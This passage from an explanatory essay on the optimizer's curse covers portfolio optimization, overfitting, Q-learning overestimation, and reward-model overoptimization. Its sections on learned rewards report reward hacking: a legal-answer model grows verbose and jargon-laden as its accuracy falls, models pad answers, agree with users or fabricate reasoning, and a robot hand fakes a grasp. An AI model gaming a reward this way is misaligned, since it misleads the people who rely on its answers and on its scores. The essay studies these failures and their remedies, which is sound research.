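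Allen and colleagues reasonably object that DeMiguel and colleagues kept the Sharpe ratios of the best and equally weighted portfolios fixed as they added assets. In American data from 1926 to 2013, dividing the market into 48 industries instead of five lowers the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.58 and raises the best portfolio's monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.16 to 0.37, or about 0.30 after correcting for the optimizer's curse. With the best ratio at 0.30 and equal weights still at 0.12, an investor would need roughly 600 months of data for optimizing over 48 industries to beat equal weights. That is still 50 years, but it is far less than the 5,900 or so months needed if the best ratio had stayed at 0.15.

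They go too far when they put observed Sharpe ratios into the formula and conclude that optimization beats equal weights on every dataset they tried, even without forecasting skill. The observed squared ratio of an optimized portfolio is too high by about N/M on average, which is the same margin the formula requires. The calculation would therefore often favor optimization even if equal weights were truly the best mix.

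A longer history also has to come from a market that has not changed. Hu (2026) proves in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* that errors in the optimized result shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so halving them takes four times as much data. The proof assumes that all the returns come from one unchanging distribution without very extreme outcomes, but no stock market has stayed the same for 250 years.

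### Newer data and longer samples

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets, with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal weights throughout. But in 19 cases, one of the original strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights, up from five in the original study. If all the strategies were really equal, chance alone would produce about seven such cases in 72 comparisons at a 10% significance level.

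Twelve of the 19 wins came from the two datasets that group American stocks by company size and by book value relative to market price. Li suspects that many reported wins over equal weights come from choosing datasets like these, and proposes testing strategies on many datasets instead.

Gelmini and Uberti also tried using all the earlier data instead of only the last 120 months. For plain mean-variance optimization, the monthly Sharpe ratios were:

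| Assets | Equal weights | Optimized on the last 120 months | Optimized on all earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Countries | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Three factor portfolios | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Twenty groups of US stocks and the market | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Twenty groups of US stocks and four factors | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

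With more data, optimization was ahead in four datasets instead of two. The industry result probably wouldn't hold after trading costs, though, because that strategy traded 34 times the portfolio's value every month. At the 0.5% rate Gelmini and Uberti use, that would cost 17% a month. They say they deducted costs, but the reported certainty equivalent of +5% a month is hard to reconcile with such a cost. The gain for the twenty groups and the market is more credible, because that strategy would cost about 0.7% a month to trade and its certainty equivalent is 1.9 percentage points a month higher than for equal weights.

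These results partly support the argument of Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010). *In Defense of Optimization* argues that equal weights appeared superior in earlier studies because those studies estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often gives implausible estimates. The paper found that optimized portfolios usually did better than equal weights out of sample when the estimates came from longer samples, or even from simple but plausible assumptions.

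Short samples can give implausible estimates. If a stock index has a volatility of 20% and a true expected excess return of 5% a year, there is a 29% chance that its average excess return over five years will be negative. An optimizer that uses this negative average as its estimate will short the index or hold none of it, although hardly any investors believe that stocks will do worse than cash in the long run.

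Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), restating the argument under the same title, write that the critics used "naïve five-year return extrapolations as forecasts", but DeMiguel and colleagues' main results used ten years. DeMiguel and colleagues also tried a sample that grew over time, as Gelmini and Uberti did later, and found that it made little difference. So longer samples don't reliably fix the optimizer's poor results, at least when the sample already covers ten years.

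### Do errors matter when assets are similar?

Kritzman defended optimizers in 2006 by arguing that small estimation errors do little harm. As *Error Maximization* explains, when assets have similar returns and risks, small errors can badly distort the weights, but the wrong portfolio then behaves much like the right one. When assets are very different, small errors shouldn't change the weights much.

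Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2017), in *Asset Allocation*, test this by raising the expected returns of two assets by one percentage point and lowering that of a third by the same amount. A similar example uses two assets with equal expected returns and a volatility of 20%. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 who invests everything in them should put half in each, but overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point and underestimates the second's by the same amount.

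| Correlation | Short positions | Chosen weights | Loss (percentage points of utility a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Allowed | 150% / −50% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | Not allowed | 100% / 0% | 0.25 |
| 0 | Allowed or not | 55% / 45% | 0.05 |

Kritzman is right about dissimilar assets. For similar ones, his argument is much stronger if the investor can't sell short, because the worst mistake is then to hold only one of two nearly identical assets. Short selling lets the optimizer bet so much on a false difference between them that their similarity no longer protects the investor. This fits a 1988 simulation study by Frost and Savarino, which found that ruling out short positions substantially improved the performance of optimized portfolios.

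The 2019 simulation by Michaud of Kritzman's eight-country example, described earlier, also measured utility, which shows the size of the loss more clearly than the Sharpe ratio:

| Risk aversion parameter | Best portfolio | Equal weights | Average optimized portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Optimizing on estimates cost the investor between 1.2 and 2.9 points, compared with between 0.1 and 0.8 for equal weights. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different indices, the optimized portfolios did about as well as equal weights.

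The countries had nearly identical returns, so the loss must come mostly from extra risk. The equal-weights figures fit an expected return of about 6% and a volatility of 17%. If the optimized portfolio in the first row also had an expected return of 6%, its volatility was about 23%. Countries with similar average returns can have good and bad years at different times, and an investor who concentrates on the one or two with the highest estimates gives up the benefit of diversifying across them.

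The two sides also assume errors of very different sizes. Kinlaw and colleagues changed each return by one percentage point, but with Michaud's 60 months of data and a volatility of 20%, the standard error of an average yearly return is about nine percentage points.

Michaud, Kritzman and Turkington all have a commercial interest in the answer. Michaud's firm sells a rival method. Kritzman is a founding partner of State Street Associates, which Turkington heads and which is part of a large financial company.

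### Investors who can forecast

All these tests use past averages as forecasts, without adding the judgment that Markowitz recommended. Allen and colleagues ask what happens if the investor has some forecasting skill, which they measure by the correlation between forecast and actual returns (the information coefficient).

In their model, each additional asset helps an optimizing investor if the squared information coefficient is greater than 1/T, where T is the number of periods of data, and hurts if it is smaller. With a coefficient of 0.07, the investor needs 204 months of data to break even. This explains why researchers who assume skill without estimation error conclude that having more assets to choose from is good for an investor, while those who assume estimation error without skill conclude that it is bad.

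They then simulated a manager who chooses among 10, 100 or 500 stocks using 60 months of data. With a coefficient of 0.001, equal weights did better than optimization in every case, and optimization did worse as the number of stocks grew. With a coefficient of 0.07, which means predicting the direction correctly 53.5% of the time, optimization did at least as well as equal weights in every case. With 500 stocks, its Sharpe ratio was more than five times that of equal weights.

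The skill that Allen and colleagues call "modest" is large if a manager has it for 500 stocks at once and the forecast errors are independent. By a standard approximation they cite, the ratio of extra return to extra risk is the coefficient times the square root of the number of stocks. That gives 0.07 × √500 = 1.6 a month, or about 5.4 a year, far beyond what real funds achieve. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a manager who is wrong about one bank is likely to be wrong about the others too.

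Their test on real stocks is more convincing. They forecast returns in Europe, the United States and Asia outside Japan with seven well-known signals, such as recent price changes and dividend yields, and tested the resulting portfolios from 2000 to 2014. They deducted trading costs of 0.5%, assumed a $500 million fund, and limited each position to the stock's typical daily trading volume. The optimized portfolios had Sharpe ratios three to four times as high as those of equally weighted portfolios in Europe and about twice as high in the United States, although few of the American differences were statistically significant.

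But forecasting skill may not explain these gains. Optimization had the higher Sharpe ratio in at least 19 of the 21 combinations of signal and region, while the forecasts were positively correlated with actual returns in only 16. So at least three of the wins used forecasts with no apparent skill. In Asia, a minimum-variance portfolio that used no return forecasts also beat equal weights. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using the covariance matrix to reduce risk. Allen and colleagues estimated that matrix with a simple model in which stocks move together only through the overall market. This leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, which they acknowledge may have helped.

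### The optimizer or its inputs?

Gelmini and Uberti ruled out short positions but kept the same 120-month estimates, which helps show whether the optimizer or its inputs are at fault. Monthly turnover in the country data fell from 787 times the portfolio's value to a tenth of its value. The Sharpe ratio rose in four of the six datasets and fell in the other two, where unrestricted optimization had already beaten equal weights.

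The absurd weights and constant trading are therefore problems with the optimizer, or at least with using it without limits, and investors can avoid them without learning anything new about future returns. Whether the portfolio then beats equal weights depends mostly on the inputs. With short positions ruled out, optimization still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights for the US industries, 0.14 against 0.22, because the limit adds no information about which industries will do well.

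The dispute between Kritzman and the critics is also mostly about inputs, specifically how large the errors in return estimates are and whether a ten-year average of past returns counts as a serious forecast. The evidence favors the critics when investors use such averages directly. It favors Kritzman when investors have better forecasts or use the optimizer mainly to control risk.

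## Machine learning systems that optimize over noisy estimates

Training a model is a form of plug-in optimization. A training program searches for the parameter values with the lowest error on a sample of data, much as an investor searches for the portfolio weights with the best past returns. Developers want low error on new cases, which the error on the sample only estimates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data, as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

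### Why training error is too low

For linear regression, an exact formula gives the size of the problem. The model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p known inputs, and least squares picks the p weights that minimize squared error over n training cases. Suppose the true relationship has this form, plus independent noise with variance σ² in each outcome.

1. The n noise terms form a point in n-dimensional space, and each dimension contributes σ² to its squared length on average. By adjusting p weights, the regression can match the noise in p of those dimensions. The squared error left in the training data therefore averages (n − p)σ².
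2. Now collect new outcomes for the same n cases. The predictions are off by the old noise that the model matched, which adds pσ², and the new noise adds nσ². The total is (n + p)σ².
3. Dividing by n gives an average training error of σ²(1 − p/n) and an average error on new outcomes of σ²(1 + p/n). The gap is 2σ²p/n.

The true weights would have an error of σ² on both the training outcomes and the new ones. The fitted model's error is σ²p/n lower than this on the training outcomes and σ²p/n higher on the new ones, the same symmetry as in the portfolio formula.

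With 100 training cases and σ² = 1, the averages are:

| Parameters | Training error | Error with the true weights | Error on new outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If the new cases also have new inputs, the error is higher still. With normally distributed inputs, it is about 1.25 for 20 parameters and 2.02 for 50.

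Searching for the best inputs is another case of the optimizer's curse. It widens the gap beyond what the formula gives, because the formula counts only the weights in the final model. If a researcher tries 1,000 irrelevant inputs and keeps the one that fits best, the model fits more than ten times as much noise as it would with one input picked in advance.

The formula requires fewer parameters than cases, so it doesn't cover large neural networks, which can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. But a low training error isn't evidence of accuracy for these networks either, so developers have to test them on data not used in training.

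### Different models that fit almost equally well

In 1996, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to what he called unstable methods, for which a small change in the training data can produce a very different model. They include decision trees and procedures that select a few inputs from a long list, while ridge regression is stable.

A decision tree splits the cases by one input at a time, for example first by age and then by income. If age and income are almost equally good for the first split, removing a few cases can change which one comes first, and then every later split can change too. The farmer's plan jumped for the same reason when two plans were nearly tied.

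Regression weights change continuously with the data, but they can change a lot when inputs are highly correlated. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the true weight on each is 0.5, and there are 100 cases with a noise variance of 1. The sum of the estimated weights has a standard error of 0.10, but their difference has a standard error of 0.63. One sample might give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next 0.2 and 0.8. Either model has a mean squared error of about 1.009 on new cases, compared with 1 for the true weights, so it is hard to tell them apart using the data. The two-asset portfolio was unstable for the same reason.

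Breiman later wrote that such near-ties are common. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from a list of 30, and he said that many of the resulting regressions generally fit within 1% of the best one.

This does little harm to ordinary predictions, but it matters more to someone who wants to know which input is important, and for predictions in unusual cases. If the first input is 2 and the second is 0, for example, one of the two models predicts 1.6 and the other 0.4. Breiman's remedy, bagging, fits a model to each of many resampled versions of the data and averages the predictions. It helps unstable methods most, because averaging smooths out the large changes in prediction that small changes in the data can cause.

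### Small changes to an input

A small change in the input can also greatly change a trained model's output. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. The model itself stays the same, so this resembles the fragility of a fixed plan more than solution sensitivity.

A model can be very reliable under random disturbances and still be easy to fool. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.004 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.016. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the score changes by 6. Noise in the training data isn't the main cause of this weakness, and more data needn't help, since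 training on different samples could produce the same weights. Neural networks aren't linear, but many behave roughly linearly over such small changes.

The two problems occur together when an optimizer searches over inputs. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how well molecules bind to a protein, then searches for the molecule with the highest prediction. The search favors molecules whose predicted binding is too high. This error may come from noisy training data, from the model being wrong about a whole class of molecules, or from many small features that happen to push the score in the same direction. Averaging over resampled data helps with noise, but much less with the other two causes.

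### How Q-learning inflates values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation, or state. After every action, it moves the estimate toward a target, which is the reward just received plus a discount factor, such as 0.95, times the highest estimate in the next state. Because the estimates are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high.

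In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider a single state with m actions that all have the same true value. The estimation errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The chance that every error is below x is ((1 + x)/2)^m, so the largest error averages (m − 1)/(m + 1). This average is 0.33 for two actions, 0.60 for four and 0.82 for ten.

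Overestimation doesn't require random errors. Van Hasselt and his co-authors prove that in a state with m equally good actions, if the errors average zero but aren't all zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. With five actions and a mean squared error of 1, that is at least 0.5. The result therefore also covers errors that arise because a program has seen few cases or uses an approximation, even if the rewards have no noise.

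The inflation then spreads backward, because an inflated value in one state enters the target for the state before it, where another maximum adds more. If each maximum adds b and the discount factor is 0.95, the highest value in a state far from the end is too high by up to b(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 20b. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100b.

In his 2010 paper *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table, and leaving had a value of $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a program that acted on those values would never leave.

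The values stay so high because of early luck. After the first few trials, a lucky bet on a single number can look worth about $35. Every bet leads back to the same table, where the lucky bet is available again, so the values of all the bets rise. Later trials correct this very slowly, because the target on the nth trial gets a weight of only 1/n and itself contains 95% of the current inflated value. By this arithmetic, going from 1,000 trials to 100,000 removes only about a fifth of the inflation. A learning rate that gave more weight to recent trials still left the bets valued at about $9.60.

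The program would still choose correctly if it overestimated every action's value by the same amount. But in roulette, leaving ends the game, so the value of leaving includes no inflated future values, and leaving looks worse than any bet.

### Two sets of estimates

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's proposed solution, keeps two sets of values and updates only one with each experience. To calculate a target for the first set, the program picks the action with the highest value in that set but uses the second set's value for that action. This applies the split-sample idea at every step. In roulette, the values approached the right answer much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

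However, the method underestimates the best action's value on average if the first set sometimes picks the wrong action, because the second set estimates the true value of the action picked. This error can be larger than the overestimation it replaces. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options spaced one unit apart, the method's estimate would be too low by 0.32 on average, while the highest estimate is too high by only 0.22.

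Choices may improve even when the value estimates barely do. In another of van Hasselt's experiments, the program crossed a small grid where each step brought a random reward of −12 or +10. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate.

Van Hasselt and colleagues extended the method to the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen. They found that DQN overestimated its future score in all 49 games tested, even though the games were deterministic. Their version, Double DQN, used an older copy of the network as the second set of values. It raised the median score across the games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

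The gains were uneven, with the score rising from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but falling from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Pong, DQN played about as well as possible despite overestimating. The best evidence that overestimation hurts performance comes from Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates began rising sharply.

An older copy of a network has many of the same errors as the current one. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of values that shared most of one network, each on different batches of experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised a standard average of the scores by 31%.

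Making the two sets more independent reduced overestimation further but didn't improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the program often underestimated the actions' values, and the gain in score was 23%. When each network also trained on its own half of the data, overestimation fell again but the scores became much worse. Nagarajan and his co-authors suggest that training on separate data requires each network to generalize better. The program needs values that rank the actions correctly, and halving the data can hurt the ranking more than removing the bias helps.

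### Learning from a fixed dataset

A program that plays a game will sooner or later try an overrated action and get a lower reward than it predicted, but a program that learns from a hospital's old records can't test its estimates this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if an action never appears in the data for some state, nothing corrects its estimated value, and taking the maximum will select that action if its value happens to be high.

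Checking the resulting policy is also harder than checking refugee assignments, because treatment involves a series of decisions. Inverse probability weighting relies on records in which every past action matches the new policy. With two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million matches. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this the "curse of horizon".

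The usual remedy is pessimism, which means ranking actions by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate. Suppose 280 of 400 patients recovered on one treatment, and all four patients recovered on another. The 95% interval for the recovery rate is about 66% to 74% for the first treatment and 40% to 100% for the second. Pessimism therefore selects the first treatment, although plug-in optimization would select the second because its estimated recovery rate is 100%.

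The argument for pessimism assumes that every action's true value R is at least its lower bound L. Let a be the action with the highest lower bound and b the action with the highest true value.

1. R(a) ≥ L(a), because the bound for a holds.
2. L(a) ≥ L(b), because a has the highest lower bound.
3. Regret is R(b) − R(a), so it is at most R(b) − L(b).

The loss therefore depends only on how far the lower bound understates the value of the best action. With plug-in optimization, a large error in the estimate for any action can cause a large loss. In practice, plug-in optimization needs data on everything it might choose, while pessimistic optimization needs good data on only one good policy.

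The guarantee is weak if the best action is rare in the data. If the second treatment actually cures 90% of patients and the first cures 70%, the pessimistic choice lowers the cure rate by 20 percentage points, and further calculation on the same records will not reveal the loss.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same principle to neural networks. The method lowers the values of actions that are unusual in the data and raises those of common ones, so the program optimizes a lower bound. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the method on two simulated robots, with data that mixed expert behavior and random movements. Performance fell as the share of random data rose. This is a natural result of staying close to past behavior when most of that behavior was bad.

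According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), pessimism does better than optimism when the data often include good actions, but whether it is always better remains an open question. A related method from Bastani and colleagues looks for policies whose improvement is likely to pass a significance test. The policy with the best expected test result stays close to the old one and offers a small but fairly certain gain.

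### Optimizing a learned reward

Because nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the preference. They then optimize against the reward model's score. In best-of-n sampling, developers sample n responses from the language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

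To measure how this affects true quality without the expense of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured how far optimization had moved the outputs away from the original model with a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

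- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 responses, 1.00 for the best of 100, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and his co-authors chose the shape of this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

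Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving away from the original model. This penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score available at any given distance from the original model.

### Why random noise doesn't explain the decline

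Random errors in the proxy would make the chosen response's score too high, but they wouldn't normally make true quality fall as the system chose from more responses. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in true quality. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its average proxy score is 3.55 and its average true quality is 1.77. With 1,000 responses, the averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29, so true quality improves even though the proxy overestimates it by more.

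Gao and his co-authors prove a version of this and conclude that something else must cause their curves to decline, unless the noise is of a kind their proof doesn't cover, such as wildly wrong scores on a few responses. They mainly attribute the decline to how the reward model scores outputs unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Noisy labels can't have caused the decline, because the gold model's labels had no noise.

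*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed error is enough. A language model can write three responses:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Misleading feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% the misleading feature. It correctly ranks A above B, which together make up 98% of the responses, but it puts the worst response first. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives:

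| n | Chance of selecting C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first, the extra samples mostly replace B with A, but later they mostly replace A with C. True quality therefore rises and then falls, even though the proxy is deterministic.

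*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce it, and gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly. The three-response example also supports the second view. If C's misleading feature were 0.9 instead of 1.0, C's proxy score would be 0.60, A would come first, and true quality would rise with every extra sample. The outcome depends on whether the proxy overrates the outputs at the very top of its ranking, and its average accuracy reveals little about that.

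### Larger models and more data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer systems. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-n on new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

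That peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, log M fits about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse.

Aouad and his co-authors treat optimization as a search for the best of many normally distributed options. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't beat picking the best of those 2M responses, which is at most about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above average. The KL divergence K sets a similar limit of √(2K), so they recommend letting K grow with log M. In best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow about in proportion to M.

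The theory assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about another, but a real reward model generalizes from the responses it has seen to new ones. Generalization makes reward models useful, but it also produces mistakes such as overrating length. The good fit in the experiments suggests that the theory's overall rate is about right, but the theory can't predict which bad outputs an optimizer will find. The experiments also used the gold model to find the best n, whereas a developer would have to ask people to rate more responses.

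Methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons can also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse, perhaps because length was only one of several features training could exploit.

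A legal example shows how bad the outcome can be. *Better Call Reward* describes a language model that learned to answer legal questions through reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Early in training, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was already falling as the reward rose:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

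*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that by the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The model had gone from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Random errors in the reward could have kept the model from improving, but they wouldn't have pushed its answers so consistently toward looking like a lawyer's work.

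*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes similar errors, in which models gain reward by padding answers, agreeing with the user or making up reasoning, without giving better answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites another example, from an automatic search over prompts. One change to the prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because it led the model to copy the expected wording. The model was no more precise at identifying defects.

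### Correcting a learned reward

The right correction depends on the kind of error. An ensemble trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, which works well against errors that differ between models but does little against errors they share. In the three-response example, an ensemble of models that all reward the same misleading feature would still rank C first. This fits the evidence that Aouad and colleagues cite, including a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

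Another approach is to optimize less. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes several recent methods for doing this. HedgeTune chooses how strongly to optimize, and Best-of-Tails adjusts between optimistic and pessimistic selection according to how extreme the highest scores are. *Whether or Where?* proposes checking true quality at each rank of the proxy score on a small audited set to decide when to limit n. In the three-response example, this check would show that the top-ranked 2% of responses have a true quality of 0.4, compared with an average of 0.74. Limiting n to 4 would keep most of the benefit. The method works for systematic errors as well as random ones, but somebody has to judge enough of the rare, high-scoring responses.

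Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that the reward model learns about the outputs that optimization now favors. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new comparisons therefore add βd log k to the gold score. Using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4βd. The benefit comes entirely through β, the term that Gao and his co-authors link mainly to unfamiliar outputs, and the loss from ordinary noise stays the same. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it must fail for large k, because the gain in the formula grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

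None of these corrections helps if the people who compare the responses make the same mistake. Gao and his co-authors mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The viewers preferred what looked like success, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded the false grasp.

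## Ways to build the uncertainty into the decision

A standard optimizer doesn't account for how reliable each estimate is, and every remedy for plug-in optimization adds that information in some form. Some remedies adjust the estimates before optimization, while others change the decision rule or adjust the solution afterward. They don't all address the same problem, and a method that makes the decision more stable can leave the forecast of its outcome as inflated as before, or inflate it further.

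### Pulling the estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy starts from a prior, which describes the true values the decision-maker would expect before seeing any estimates. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation p, and the estimate V is the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation s. Given the estimate, the expected true value, or posterior mean, is

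m + k(V − m), where k = p² / (p² + s²).

In the simplest form of shrinkage, the decision-maker keeps a fraction k of the estimate's distance from the prior mean, and k is smaller for noisier estimates.

For example, a company expects projects of a certain type to be worth €6 million on average, with a standard deviation of €3 million. It estimates project A at €10 million with a standard error of €2 million, and project B at €12 million with a standard error of €6 million. It should keep 69% of the distance between A's estimate and the €6 million mean, but only 20% of the distance for B. The posterior means are €8.8 million for A and €7.2 million for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

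If the prior is right, choosing by posterior means removes the optimizer's curse completely. Let V now stand for all the estimates together.

1. Each option's posterior mean is the expected value of its true value given V.
2. The decision-maker chooses the option c with the highest posterior mean. This choice depends only on V, so given V, the expected true value of c is its posterior mean.
3. The promised value is that same posterior mean. Expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible V, and so it is zero on average.

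No other way of using the same estimates has a higher expected delivered value, because c has the highest expected true value whatever V turns out to be.

Raw estimates don't have this property, even when they are unbiased. Unbiased means that repeated estimates of the same true value would average out to that value. The decision-maker instead starts from an estimate and has to work out what true value to expect.

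The proof assumes that the prior is correct, and some of the disappointment returns when it is wrong. The table shows this effect for three options when the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The decision-maker knows the mean of the true values but may be wrong about their spread.

| Assumed standard deviation of the true values | Share of the estimate kept | Promised value | Delivered value | Expected disappointment |
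|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | 100% | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A flat prior, which treats all true values as equally likely, leaves the optimizer's curse fully in place, even though it may look like the neutral choice. In portfolio problems it makes almost no correction. An investor with a flat prior on expected returns, a known covariance matrix and 25 years of data should reduce every position by only about 4%.

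Delivered value is the same in every row because the prior doesn't affect the ranking when the estimates are equally noisy. With unequal noise, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong choice. If the company thought that the true values of its projects had a standard deviation of €10 million, it would value A at €9.8 million and B at €10.4 million, and choose B.

One way to get a prior is to look at how much the estimates vary. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins, each labelled with the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box is labelled 50, and its dice have only one side, so the label is exact. The other nine have 20-sided dice and labels between 36 and 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box labelled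 50.

The nine labels are too few to estimate the prior well. They average 48.6, with a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so nearly all the variation must be noise. This suggests k = 1 − 66.5/71.5 = 0.07 and an estimate of 49.4 coins for the box labelled 60, which makes the exact box the better choice. But the James–Stein formula, a standard method for this kind of problem, gives k = 0.30 and an estimate of 52 coins, which would lead to choosing the wrong box.

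James–Stein shrinkage has an advantage that doesn't depend on any prior. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, for three or more quantities estimated together, a suitable form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. But this guarantee covers only the total, so shrinkage may make the estimate of a truly exceptional option less accurate, and that is often the option the decision-maker wants to find.

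### Shrinking the covariance matrix

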